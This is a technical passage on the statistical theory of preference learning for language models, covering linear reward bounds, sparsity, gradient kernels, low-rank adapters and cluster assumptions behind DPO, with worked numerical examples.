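The probabilities of 30 words contain most of the information needed for this task. The researchers also proved a version of their theorem for the weighted average of word vectors, which has as many dimensions as the embedding. But the embedding did better, and the two had only a weak linear relationship. Liu and colleagues' look-up table suggests the same gap, since a trained transformer's representations were more useful than perfect predictions. Part of the embeddings' success must come from something the next-word probabilities leave out.

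### Hidden states and a trained head

The sentence-completion theory assumes that a linear classifier on the true probabilities can solve the task. Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derive this by assuming that a hidden Markov model generates the text. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random from word to word, and each state has its own probabilities of producing words. The task is to recover a label that depends linearly on the probabilities of the hidden states given the text.

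A two-state example shows how a language model's word predictions can determine the probabilities of hidden states. Suppose a favourable state produces "good" 60% of the time, "bad" 10% and "film" 30%, while an unfavourable state produces them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. If the model predicts "good" with probability 50%, "bad" 20% and "film" 30%, the hidden state must be favourable with probability 80%, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. In general, the predictions G equal a matrix W of word probabilities times the vector of state probabilities. If the columns of W are linearly independent, a linear function of G recovers the state probabilities, and another gives the label.

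The columns can be independent only if the vocabulary has at least as many words as there are hidden states. Wei and colleagues expect more states than words in realistic settings, so they relax the condition in two ways. The first is prompt tuning, which adds a trained vector in front of the text. This vector can remove irrelevant states from the prediction, so only the states that matter for the task need independent columns. The second is to add memory to the model of language, with cells that keep their contents for the whole text. A cell might hold the subject of a sentence or its sentiment while the hidden state tracks the grammar. A classifier with an attention mechanism can then pick out the positions that give the most information about the relevant cell.

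In simulations with a vocabulary of ten symbols, prompt tuning did much better than a trained head alone, especially with more than ten hidden states. A head with attention reached nearly 100% accuracy when the data had a persistent memory. These results support the theory, but the data came from the same kind of process that the theory assumes. The theorems also require the pretrained model to output exact probabilities.

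### The gap to preference learning

We could try to extend the sentence-completion idea to preferences, but we would have to assume that people on the web comment on answers the way labellers would judge them. To score an answer about the Moon landing, we could add "For a six-year-old, this answer is" after it and compare the probabilities of "clear" and "confusing" as the next word. Using the difference as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model would lead to a linear reward model of the kind examined in the next section. However, next-word prediction doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, since a page for physicists might praise the lecture on relativity.

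Adapting the language-model theorems from classes to comparisons may be easier than accounting for changes to the model. In these theorems, the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a classifier or a prompt changes, whereas RLHF and DPO usually change the weights. Wei and colleagues treat the model as a black box for this reason and call the analysis of fine-tuning a major open question. Reinforcement learning also changes which answers the model writes, so a guarantee for the original model's answers may not apply to later ones.

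These theorems also don't establish how many labels are needed. Saunshi et al. and Wei et al. show that a good classifier exists, but finding it could take many examples. In the hidden Markov model, text comes from a single stationary source, whereas in real pretraining, developers such as Olmo 3's change the mix of data between stages.

### Four tests for an assumption

Nobody can yet derive the right premise for preference learning, so theorists usually assume one and prove what follows. This is reasonable, but the result is only as good as the premise. Four tests help to judge whether a premise is a good one.

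A theorem's assumption about a pretrained model should follow from pretraining or at least be measurable. The graph theory of contrastive learning does well by this standard, because its embeddings follow from the loss and researchers could measure the overlap it needs. Researchers can also measure whether embeddings form Gaussian clusters. But they can't measure how far a model is from the minimum possible loss on web text, so that distance is a poor basis for a theorem, even though the theorem that uses it is correct.

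The property should also hold in real models and fail in untrained ones. Even a network with random weights might place two prompts close together because they share words, so finding this in a pretrained model doesn't show that pretraining caused it. The trained and untrained models have to share an architecture and be measured the same way. Saunshi and colleagues found that a random projection of GPT-2's probabilities gave only 67.5% accuracy on film reviews, but those probabilities came from a trained model, so this result can't replace a test on an untrained one. It would be more convincing to measure the property at several points during pretraining and check that fewer labels are needed as it gets stronger.

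A useful assumption about pretraining predicts how many examples a model needs to learn a task, which an experiment could contradict. "Pretraining supplies good features" makes no such prediction, because it is compatible with needing a hundred labels or a million. The predicted number should also be much higher for mathematics than for format or tone, since mathematics takes far more examples. Of the theorems above, only the one about brackets gives a number of examples, and it is for a task that no real model needs to learn.

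Finally, the assumption shouldn't contain the conclusion. If we assume that embeddings sort all prompts into ten groups with one preferred style of answer in each, a small number of labels will obviously be enough, and the proof adds little. A theorem that assumes the base model already writes good answers often enough can have the same problem if nobody explains why it does. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning without some assumption about the task, but we should be able to test the claim about the pretrained model on prompts and preferences that played no part in choosing the assumption. If checking it takes as many labels as training would have, the assumption may still explain why alignment worked, but a developer can't use it to predict how many labels to collect.

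## Assuming the pretrained model supplies fixed features

The simplest assumption is that a pretrained model's embeddings already contain every feature that determines which answer people prefer. Preference training then only has to learn how much each feature counts. This is a standard statistical problem, so we can estimate how many comparisons it takes.

### One weight per feature

Let φ(x, y) be the embedding of a prompt x followed by a response y. It is a list of d numbers, or features. The assumption is that the true reward is

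r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

for some unknown weights θ, and that φ stays the same throughout preference training. In practice, φ is usually a language model without its last layer, and θ is a new last layer with a single output.

Real embeddings have thousands of features without obvious meanings, but suppose there were only two, plainness and accuracy. The plain Moon answer scores 0.9 and 0.8, and the lecture on relativity scores 0.1 and 0.9. If the weights are 3 and 2, the rewards are 4.3 and 2.1. In the Bradley-Terry model, this difference of 2.2 gives a 90% chance that a labeller picks the plain answer.

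Because the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, only the difference between the two embeddings matters. For pair i, let zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻), the preferred embedding minus the rejected one. The probability of the label we observed is σ(θ·zᵢ). If the labels are independent, we multiply these probabilities, and the weights that make the whole dataset most likely are the ones that minimise

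−Σᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it might if it updated all the network's weights.

### The cost of each dimension

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this method. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the estimate from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

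(1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*)·zᵢ)² ≤ C · (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where C is a fixed constant. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference, taken over the pairs in the training set.

The d appears because random noise in the labels can shift the estimate in any of d directions, and each direction adds an error of roughly 1/n. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If M is the largest reward difference the assumptions allow, γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). The factor 1/γ² is about 26 for M = 1 and about 22,600 for M = 5.

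The bound gets worse when preferences are clearer because it concerns the size of the reward difference. When the difference is 5, labellers choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, so a few labels are enough to rank the two answers. But those labels are little help in determining whether the difference is 4 or 6. Ranking the answers may therefore take far fewer comparisons than estimating the difference.

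Zhu and colleagues also cover rankings of several answers, such as those used for InstructGPT. Splitting each ranking into pairs still works, but n in the bound is the number of rankings, not pairs. This supports counting InstructGPT's data as about 33,000 judgements instead of several hundred thousand. With enough data, fitting the probability of each whole ranking is more accurate than splitting it.

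### Directions missing from the comparisons

The error in the bound is an average over the training pairs, so it may not indicate the error on other pairs. Suppose every Moon comparison pairs an accurate plain answer with an equally accurate lecture. The two answers never differ in accuracy, so any weight on accuracy fits the labels equally well. The learnt reward could then favour a plainly worded answer that is false.

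Zhu and colleagues cover such directions by adding a small number λ to the measured spread of the data in every direction. This adds λB² to the right side of the bound, where B is an upper limit on the length of θ. For a direction that never appears in the data, the guarantee is no better than the limit B we assumed at the start. If a direction appears in one pair in 10,000, we need about 10,000 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee for it as for a direction that appears in every pair. A small alignment dataset can therefore teach a model the right tone but almost nothing about rare problems, even if the features are perfect.

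The problem gets worse when a model searches for answers with high estimated rewards. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimate lowers expected reward by at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons there are. This can happen when one response appears in a single comparison and wins by luck. Its estimated reward is then very high, and further comparisons between the other responses don't correct the mistake.

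Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward. In the same example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The comparisons still have to cover the features of the best answers well, but they don't have to cover those of bad ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model has a similar benefit, because it keeps the answers close to the kind that labellers compared.

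### When only a few features matter

No method can improve on the d/n rate for linear rewards without further assumptions. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) therefore assumes that only k of the d weights are non-zero. The best possible squared error is then proportional to (k/n) ln(d/k).

The logarithm arises because we have to find out which features matter. There are about 7 × 10^53 ways to choose 20 features from 4,096, but specifying one of those choices takes only about 179 bits. The table gives the number of comparisons needed for a squared error of 0.01 in this case, without the constants. With an error of this size, a predicted reward difference is typically off by 0.1, enough to change a preference from 50% to 52.5%.

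| Method | Squared error proportional to | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate of all 4,096 weights | d/n | 410,000 |
| Best choice of 20 features | (k/n) ln(d/k) | 10,600 |
| Penalty on total weight, features nearly independent | (k/n) ln d | 16,600 |
| Penalty on total weight, any features | √((k/n) ln d) | 1.7 million |

Sparsity reduces the requirement by a factor of almost 40, but only if we can find the right features. There are too many sets of 20 to try them all. In practice, we can instead add β(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) to the loss, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. But for arbitrary features, this method has a worse guarantee than the ordinary estimate at this level of precision.

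The better guarantee requires that small groups of features don't largely duplicate one another. One sufficient condition is that, after suitable scaling, the average product of any two features' differences is at most 1/(32k), or 0.0016 in the example. A real language model's features are unlikely to be that independent. The guarantee also requires some pairs of embeddings to be at least √(d/2) apart, which is about 45 here. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with this distance unless the weights shrink to compensate.

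Even without these difficulties, the numbers in the table are useful only for comparing methods. When reward differences are at most 1, the proved bound for the best choice of 20 features has a constant of about 1,300. With δ = 0.05, it guarantees a squared error of 0.01 only after about 14 million comparisons. The constant could be much larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that 10,600 comparisons are enough.

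It is also unclear why preferences should be sparse in a model's own coordinates, since good next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee it. If we rotated every embedding and changed the output layer to compensate, the model would make the same predictions, but a reward that depended on 20 coordinates before the rotation might depend on all 4,096 afterwards.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining enters these theorems only through φ. A network of the same size with random weights also has 4,096 features, so the d/n rate gives 410,000 comparisons for it too. But a linear reward on random features would probably be wrong. If the features don't distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, no choice of θ can do so, and more labels won't help.

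The theory therefore assumes the most important part of the explanation, that the pretrained model has supplied the right features. Given those features, we can use it to calculate how many comparisons we need, but not to determine whether the model has them or how much pretraining they take. As the last section showed, low pretraining loss doesn't guarantee the right features. Zhu and colleagues also point out that they keep φ fixed for simplicity, while reward training for InstructGPT could change it.

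Yao and colleagues ran a limited test on real preferences. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 2,048 features, and trained only a linear reward on top, using 800 to 3,200 human comparisons from a dialogue dataset. Adding the sparsity penalty raised accuracy on new pairs by at least 3%. The reward kept about 92 features with 800 comparisons and 154 with 3,200, and it kept similar shares of the features on a second dataset. If a small fixed set of features determined preferences, we might expect the number kept to level off as the data grew. But the researchers also weakened the penalty as they added data, which would keep more features anyway.

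The penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9% when the entire network was trained. This fits the idea that sparsity matters most when the features are fixed and labels are scarce. But both experiments compare ways of training a reward, not pretrained features with untrained ones, so they don't show how much pretraining helped.

In the film-review experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, fine-tuning all of GPT-2's weights beat a linear classifier on its embeddings by about 4 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy lost by keeping features fixed. Sentiment is probably easier to read from an embedding than the quality of a long answer, so the gap could be larger for preferences. One could test the premise directly by fitting linear rewards to embeddings from successive stages of pretraining, using the same preference pairs each time. If the premise holds, accuracy with unlimited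 labels should rise as pretraining continues.

### From the last layer to the whole network

A similar theory can describe training that changes every weight, provided the weights don't move far. Let f(x; w) be a network's output for input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the pretrained weights. The first-order expansion is

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Linearizing the model around w₀ again gives a linear model with fixed features, where the features are now the gradients and the unknown weights are the changes w − w₀.

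An 8-billion-parameter network has 8 billion gradient features. The d/n rate would then ask for 800 billion comparisons to reach a squared error of 0.01, so counting features is no use. We need to look at how similar the gradients of different inputs are, which the gradient kernel measures:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

A small gradient descent step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to K(x, x′). If the kernel is large between questions about the Moon landing and questions about volcanoes, training on a label for one also changes the model's answers to the other.

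In the theory of kernel methods, the effective dimension Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) replaces d, where the λⱼ are the kernel's eigenvalues (the strengths of its independent directions) and λ sets how strongly we penalise large changes. Directions much weaker than λ add little to the sum. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j² and λ = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 157, even if the model has billions of weights. A pretrained model could therefore need few labels if its strongest gradient directions are also the ones that determine preferences. None of the kernel experiments below measured whether this holds for human preferences.

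### Tests of the gradient kernel

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language-classification tasks. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words, and gave it 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. They turned each task into a missing-word problem, for example by adding "This is" and a blank after a review. The table compares fine-tuning all the weights with a classifier based only on the pretrained model's kernel.

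| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks in at least some settings. This doesn't show that fine-tuning itself behaves like a kernel classifier, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the first-order expansion reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same during training. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently.

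This is encouraging for simple classification, but half of the improvement is a low threshold. On SNLI, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 8 points, and by 12 with four times the data, which suggests that fine-tuning was learning new features as well as reweighting old ones. On TREC, the gap shrank with more data but was still 15 points.

The wording of the task mattered a great deal. On some tasks, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points without the missing-word format but by only 3 points with it. The format for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model little sign that it should name a type of question. Fixed gradient features seem to work best when the new task closely resembles what the model did in pretraining.

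The theorem in the same paper relies on this resemblance. Malladi and colleagues assume that, in the limit of infinite width, the pretrained model solves the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. They then prove that fine-tuning with a suitable prompt follows the kernel approximation, because the weights need to change very little. The theorem explains why the approximation could hold in a pretrained network, but it assumes most of the data efficiency we want to explain. They suggest partially checking the assumption by comparing two models of different widths to see whether the wider one starts out closer to the right answers.

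Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make the linear approximation hold by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on two tasks and measured the gap between its outputs and those of the approximation.

| Penalty strength | Gap, grammaticality (CoLA) | Accuracy | Gap, sentiment (SST-2) | Accuracy |
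|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought both models closer to the approximation with almost no loss of accuracy. On the sentiment task, though, a weak penalty left a larger gap than no penalty. In theory, a stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to w₀, but the bound on the gap still grows with training time. RLHF and DPO also use a different penalty, which limits changes in the model's output probabilities, and those can stay similar while the weights move far.

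Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also hoped to predict results before training from the ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. When they trained the same set of weights on four tasks, lower ratios went with higher accuracy. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, which could explain the pattern. On one task, IMDb film reviews, changing which weights were trained moved the ratio from under 10 to almost 5,900, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. So far, the ratio is not a convincing way to predict how much data a model needs.

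### One update at a time

The first-order expansion is more accurate for a single small update than for a whole training run, because it can use the kernel of the model as it is at that moment. Take a language model that has just trained on a response y′ to a prompt x′. Its log-probabilities for another prompt x change by approximately

Δ log π(·|x) ≈ −η · A(x) · K(x, x′) · G(x′, y′)

Here η is the size of the step. G is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the training target, so it is large when the model gives the target a low probability. K spreads the change to other prompts, and A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. For a long response, we add up the contributions of its tokens.

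This equation shows a side effect of training on rejected answers. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Once their wording differs, each later token of the rejected response follows text that the preferred response doesn't contain, so the update there mainly lowers that token's probability.

Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the rejected response uses the last. A gradient step that lowers this token's probability also raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 88.7%, 8.7%, 2.6% and 0.02%. The rejected token loses less than 0.1 percentage points, but the most likely token gains nearly 9, mostly from the second most likely. If that second token was the start of a good plain answer, the model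 is now less likely to write it.

This happens because pretraining has made the predictions uneven. In an untrained network that gives 50,000 tokens nearly equal probabilities, lowering one token's probability raises all the others by almost the same amount. Starting from a pretrained model can therefore make preference labels less effective in one respect while making them more effective in others.

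### Fewer weights, but not always fewer labels

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers does not necessarily take less data.

Malladi and colleagues' explanation of LoRA suggests that the adapter saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Training starts with random numbers in B and zeros in A, so the gradient for A is a random projection of the gradient for the full matrix. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection with enough dimensions nearly preserves the inner products between a given set of vectors. The adapter therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If both follow that kernel, they learn nearly the same function from the same examples.

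Researchers can also restrict training much more severely. They pick a random subspace of the weights and train only m numbers, which a fixed random matrix P turns into a change in all the weights:

w = w₀ + Pv, where v has m entries

A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trained parameters, m, that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, often 90%. According to the abstract of *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a RoBERTa model reached 90% on a paraphrase recognition task with only 200 trained parameters. The abstract also reports that intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining and tends to be lower in larger models. The fall during pretraining is better evidence about pretraining than a low intrinsic dimension alone, because it links intrinsic dimension to the amount of pretraining.

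If the first-order expansion holds, a reward within this subspace is linear in v, and the d/n rate applies with d = m. For m = 200 and a squared error of 0.01, this gives 20,000 comparisons, ignoring the constant factor. For the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, it would give 1,300 at the same error.

These figures assume that the subspace contains the true reward, but reaching 90% of full performance doesn't show that it does. The model with 13 trained parameters stayed about 5 points behind full fine-tuning, and more examples might not close that gap, because even the best values for those parameters could fall short. Higher performance targets also require more comparisons. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, nearly matching full fine-tuning took thousands or tens of thousands of trained parameters, and for 10,000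 parameters the d/n rate gives a million comparisons.

Reinforcement learning also used about 90,000 scored attempts to find the 13 numbers. A modest number of labels can be enough in principle to identify the right point in a small subspace, even when the usual training method needs far more feedback to find it.

### Changing only the output layer

A stricter test of fixed features is to freeze everything in a language model except the linear output layer, which converts the last hidden state into a score for every token. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines superficial knowledge as whatever a pretrained model can do after only this layer changes. On reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, changing the output layer was not enough for good performance, and the paper concludes that alignment for reasoning goes beyond superficial knowledge.

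One likely reason is that the output layer can only use what is already in the hidden state. To solve a word problem, the model has to work out intermediate steps, and a new output layer can't add calculations that the earlier layers don't perform. It can extract an answer that the hidden state already represents linearly. It may also lead to better later tokens by changing the early ones, but it can't change how the network processes those tokens.

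*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that training only the output layer is a poor way to find a short adaptation. On Olmo3-7B, it gave neither a short program nor high accuracy in mathematics. The program is long because the layer, with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, has about 410 million weights, or 6.6 × 10^9 bits at 16 bits each. That is about 1,300 times the 5 × 10^6 bits with which pretrained Olmo3-7B reached its best GSM8K score by other methods. The paper also argues that superficial knowledge need not be restricted to what a linear layer can read.

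This reply convincingly defends the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a small change in an earlier layer can alter behaviour more than a large change in the last one. It doesn't defend the linear reward model, which requires linear features. Failure at writing solutions also doesn't show whether linear rewards work, because a reward head judges a finished answer and has only one output. It may be easy to judge tone from the final hidden state, but judging whether a proof is correct might require calculations the frozen network never made.

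Without the linear assumption, the d/n rate would also no longer apply, and we would have to return to the finite-class bound for short programs. For programs of the length Olmo3-7B needed to reach its best GSM8K score, that bound requires hundreds of millions of labels.

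## Assuming that embeddings form clusters

Learning a linear reward requires labels for every feature that matters. Under the cluster assumption, we would need far fewer labels, because a label for one prompt would apply to every prompt in the same tight cluster.

### Finding groups before naming them

The assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, where a learner gets many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. The learner can find the clusters from the unlabelled examples and needs the labels only to name them. Seeger proposed the idea, and Rigollet made it precise in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (2007). As *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) presents it, the clusters don't overlap and the best possible label is the same everywhere within a cluster. A learner that knows the clusters can then label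 each one by majority vote among its labelled examples.

Labellers may still disagree within a cluster. Let δ be the share of labels on the majority side minus the share on the minority side. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote among m independent labels is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−mδ²/2), so the error falls exponentially with m. If labellers agree 90% of the time (δ = 0.8), one cluster takes 12 labels for 95% confidence, the same as a single comparison. To classify 20 clusters correctly with 95% confidence overall, we need 21 labels per cluster, or 420 in total. The number of labels per cluster grows only with the logarithm of the number of clusters and doesn't depend on the number of embedding dimensions.

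This guarantee covers only prompts inside clusters. Rigollet concluded that unlabelled data can be expected to reduce only part of a learner's excess error. Unlabelled data does not help with prompts between clusters, which could well include unusual requests.

The clusters also have to match people's preferences. A model might group prompts by topic, so that a child's question about the Moon lies next to a physicist's. A majority vote would then give both people the same kind of answer, simple or technical, however many labels we collected.

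Finding the clusters can be difficult too. According to *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019), Singh, Nowak and Zhu proved in 2008 that, under suitable conditions, a learner with m unlabelled examples can do as well as one that knows the clusters exactly. The gap η between clusters has to satisfy

η > C₀ · ((log m)² / m)^(1/N)

where N is the number of dimensions and C₀ is a constant. With a trillion unlabelled examples, the factor after C₀ is 0.12 in 10 dimensions but 0.995 in 4,096. In a space as large as a language model's embeddings, even a trillion examples would barely reduce the gap that this theorem requires. The theorem also takes the clusters as already present in the data, whereas pretraining would have to create them by moving texts with the same preferred answer close together.

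### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is a reason to expect such structure. It holds that a language model represents a concept, such as tense or sentiment, as a direction in its embedding space. Park, Choe and Veitch formalised it for language models in 2023. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their framework, in which the probability of the next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the text's embedding and γ(y) is the token's output vector. A direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if moving the embedding along it makes the attribute more likely. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes how the framework connects this intervention with two other tests: whether the concept occupies a subspace and whether a linear classifier can detect it.

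There is also an argument that pretraining produces these directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and proves that a model which matches the log-odds of the next token will represent those concepts linearly, whatever its architecture. Some evidence from real models is consistent with this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that linear classifiers can read times, places and the truth of a statement from a model's internal vectors. It also cites an experiment on saved checkpoints that gives more direct evidence about pretraining, because concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in training.

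But embeddings can vary along a direction without forming clusters. For example, requests could be spread evenly from "explain simply" to "explain technically". A linear classifier could still divide them in the middle, but there would be no gap between the two sides, and classifying the requests near the boundary would take the most labels.

The directions may not be orthogonal either. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out that some features are not one-dimensional and that networks may pack many features into almost orthogonal directions, which then interfere with one another. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly orthogonal directions, but this packing lets the number of features a model can store grow exponentially with its number of neurons, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

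Pretraining doesn't determine the angles between embeddings, because stretching or shearing all the embeddings can leave the model's predictions unchanged, just as rotating them can. For example, a shear can turn the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a "causal" inner product, and Jiang and colleagues call it surprising that ordinary angles sometimes reflect meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. A theorem that relies on ordinary angles therefore needs an assumption beyond the general hypothesis.

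### Pairs of Gaussian clusters

Im and Li turn these ideas into a theorem about DPO. They consider K values, which could be personality traits, moral beliefs or political views. Their examples come from an Anthropic dataset in which a model decides whether it would make a given statement. For risk aversion, the model should agree with a cluster of statements that a cautious investor would make and reject the opposite cluster, which contains statements from people who enjoy large risks.

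The embeddings in the two clusters for value i follow the Gaussian distributions

N(b + cᵢ, v²I) and N(b − cᵢ, v²I)

The concept directions cᵢ for different values are orthogonal, and each has length 1. The vector b is a component that all embeddings share. It is orthogonal to every concept direction and has length l_b between 1/4 and 1/2. The standard deviation in each of the d dimensions is v. The training set has Q prompts from each cluster, so there are 2KQ preference pairs. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred response and the same rejected response, and every label is correct.

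The model has to learn all K values at once, and each prompt has one correct answer. "Diverse human values" here means a variety of subjects, not people who disagree about the same prompt.

### How the reward margin grows

The theorem covers responses of a single token and training that changes only the last layer. Its central equation describes how the reward margin of prompt j changes:

τ · drⱼ/dt = (β²/N) · Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · sᵢⱼ · (g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ))

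Here N = 2KQ is the number of training pairs, τ is the inverse of the learning rate and g(x) is the embedding of prompt x. The factor σ(−rᵢ) gives less weight to pairs the model has already learnt. The factor sᵢⱼ is 2 if both prompts have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if the two tokens are swapped, and 0 if the prompts have no token in common. A training pair therefore affects another prompt only if the two prompts share a response token and their embeddings point in similar or opposite directions.

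If l_b = 1/2 and we ignore the random spread, two cautious statements have embeddings with a dot product of 1.25, so training on one raises the other's margin with a strength of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. A cautious statement and a reckless one have a dot product of −0.75 and opposite preferences, so the strength is −2 × −0.75 = 1.5. Learning to reject reckless statements therefore also helps the model agree with cautious ones.

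At the start, σ(−r) is 1/2 for every pair. Adding up the Q examples in each of the two clusters gives 2Q, and dividing by N = 2KQ leaves each margin growing at a rate of β²/K. Doubling the number of values halves this rate. Other values interfere only through the shared component b, and only if they use some of the same response tokens. Im and Li keep this interference small by requiring Z ≤ 1/(4l_b²), where Z is the most times any token appears among the responses.

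The analysis stops at time Kτ log 3/(5β²). By then, if the random spread hasn't been unusually bad, every training margin is between 0.027 and 1.10. A new prompt from the same cluster has nearly the same dot products with the training prompts, so its margin follows a similar path and also becomes positive.

As with the Moon answers, a positive margin doesn't necessarily make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.027 raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by only about 32%. Im and Li point out that even the largest margin would leave the rejected response more likely if the reference model gave it more than 3^(1/β) times the probability of the preferred one, which is about 59,000 times for the same β.

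### The error bound

With high probability, according to the theorem, the share of new prompts with the wrong sign is at most

2KQ² e^(−Q/45)

For K = 10, the bound is 1.7 at 700 prompts per cluster, which is vacuous. It falls to 0.055 at 875 prompts and 0.0045 at 1,000. Im and Li describe the result as needing more than 875 samples per value, but Q is the number of prompts in one cluster and each value has two clusters, so the figure per value is 1,750.

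Keeping the bound at 5% requires Q to grow with log K. The table compares the result with the majority vote described earlier, which assumes that the learner already knows the clusters.

| Number of values | Majority vote, labels per cluster | Majority vote, total | Im and Li's error formula, labels per cluster | Im and Li's error formula, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 420 | 880 | 17,600 |
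| 100 | 29 | 5,800 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 72,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

The majority vote figures allow 10% of labels to be wrong, while Im and Li's formula assumes perfect labels. In both cases, the total number of labels needed grows slightly faster than the number of values. By the error formula alone, a preference set the size of Olmo 3's would be enough for about 130 values if each value had an equal share of the labels.

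Unlike most of the theorems discussed so far, this one gives a number of preference labels small enough to collect, but the number applies only if the theorem's other conditions hold.

### What the clusters would have to look like

One condition is that the embeddings have at most 5Q dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so Q must be at least 820. The number of labels therefore still depends on the dimension, as it did for linear rewards, even though the cluster assumption alone would remove that dependence.

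The clusters must also be very tight. The standard deviation v can be at most 1/(32√Q), or about 0.0011 when Q is 820. In 4,096 dimensions, this puts a typical embedding about 0.07 from the centre of its cluster, while the two centres for each value are 2 apart.

With clusters like these, one label per cluster would be enough. Two prompts in the same cluster would be about 0.1 apart, and prompts from different clusters would be at least 1.4 apart, so we could copy the label of the nearest labelled prompt and almost never be wrong. Ten values would then need 20 labels instead of 17,600. Most of the data efficiency therefore comes from assuming that the clusters exist. The theorem adds a guarantee that DPO, stopped early, will find the answer that is already obvious from the clusters.

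The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, which the main text gives as at least

1 − 8KQ^(9/4) · exp(−min(c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256))

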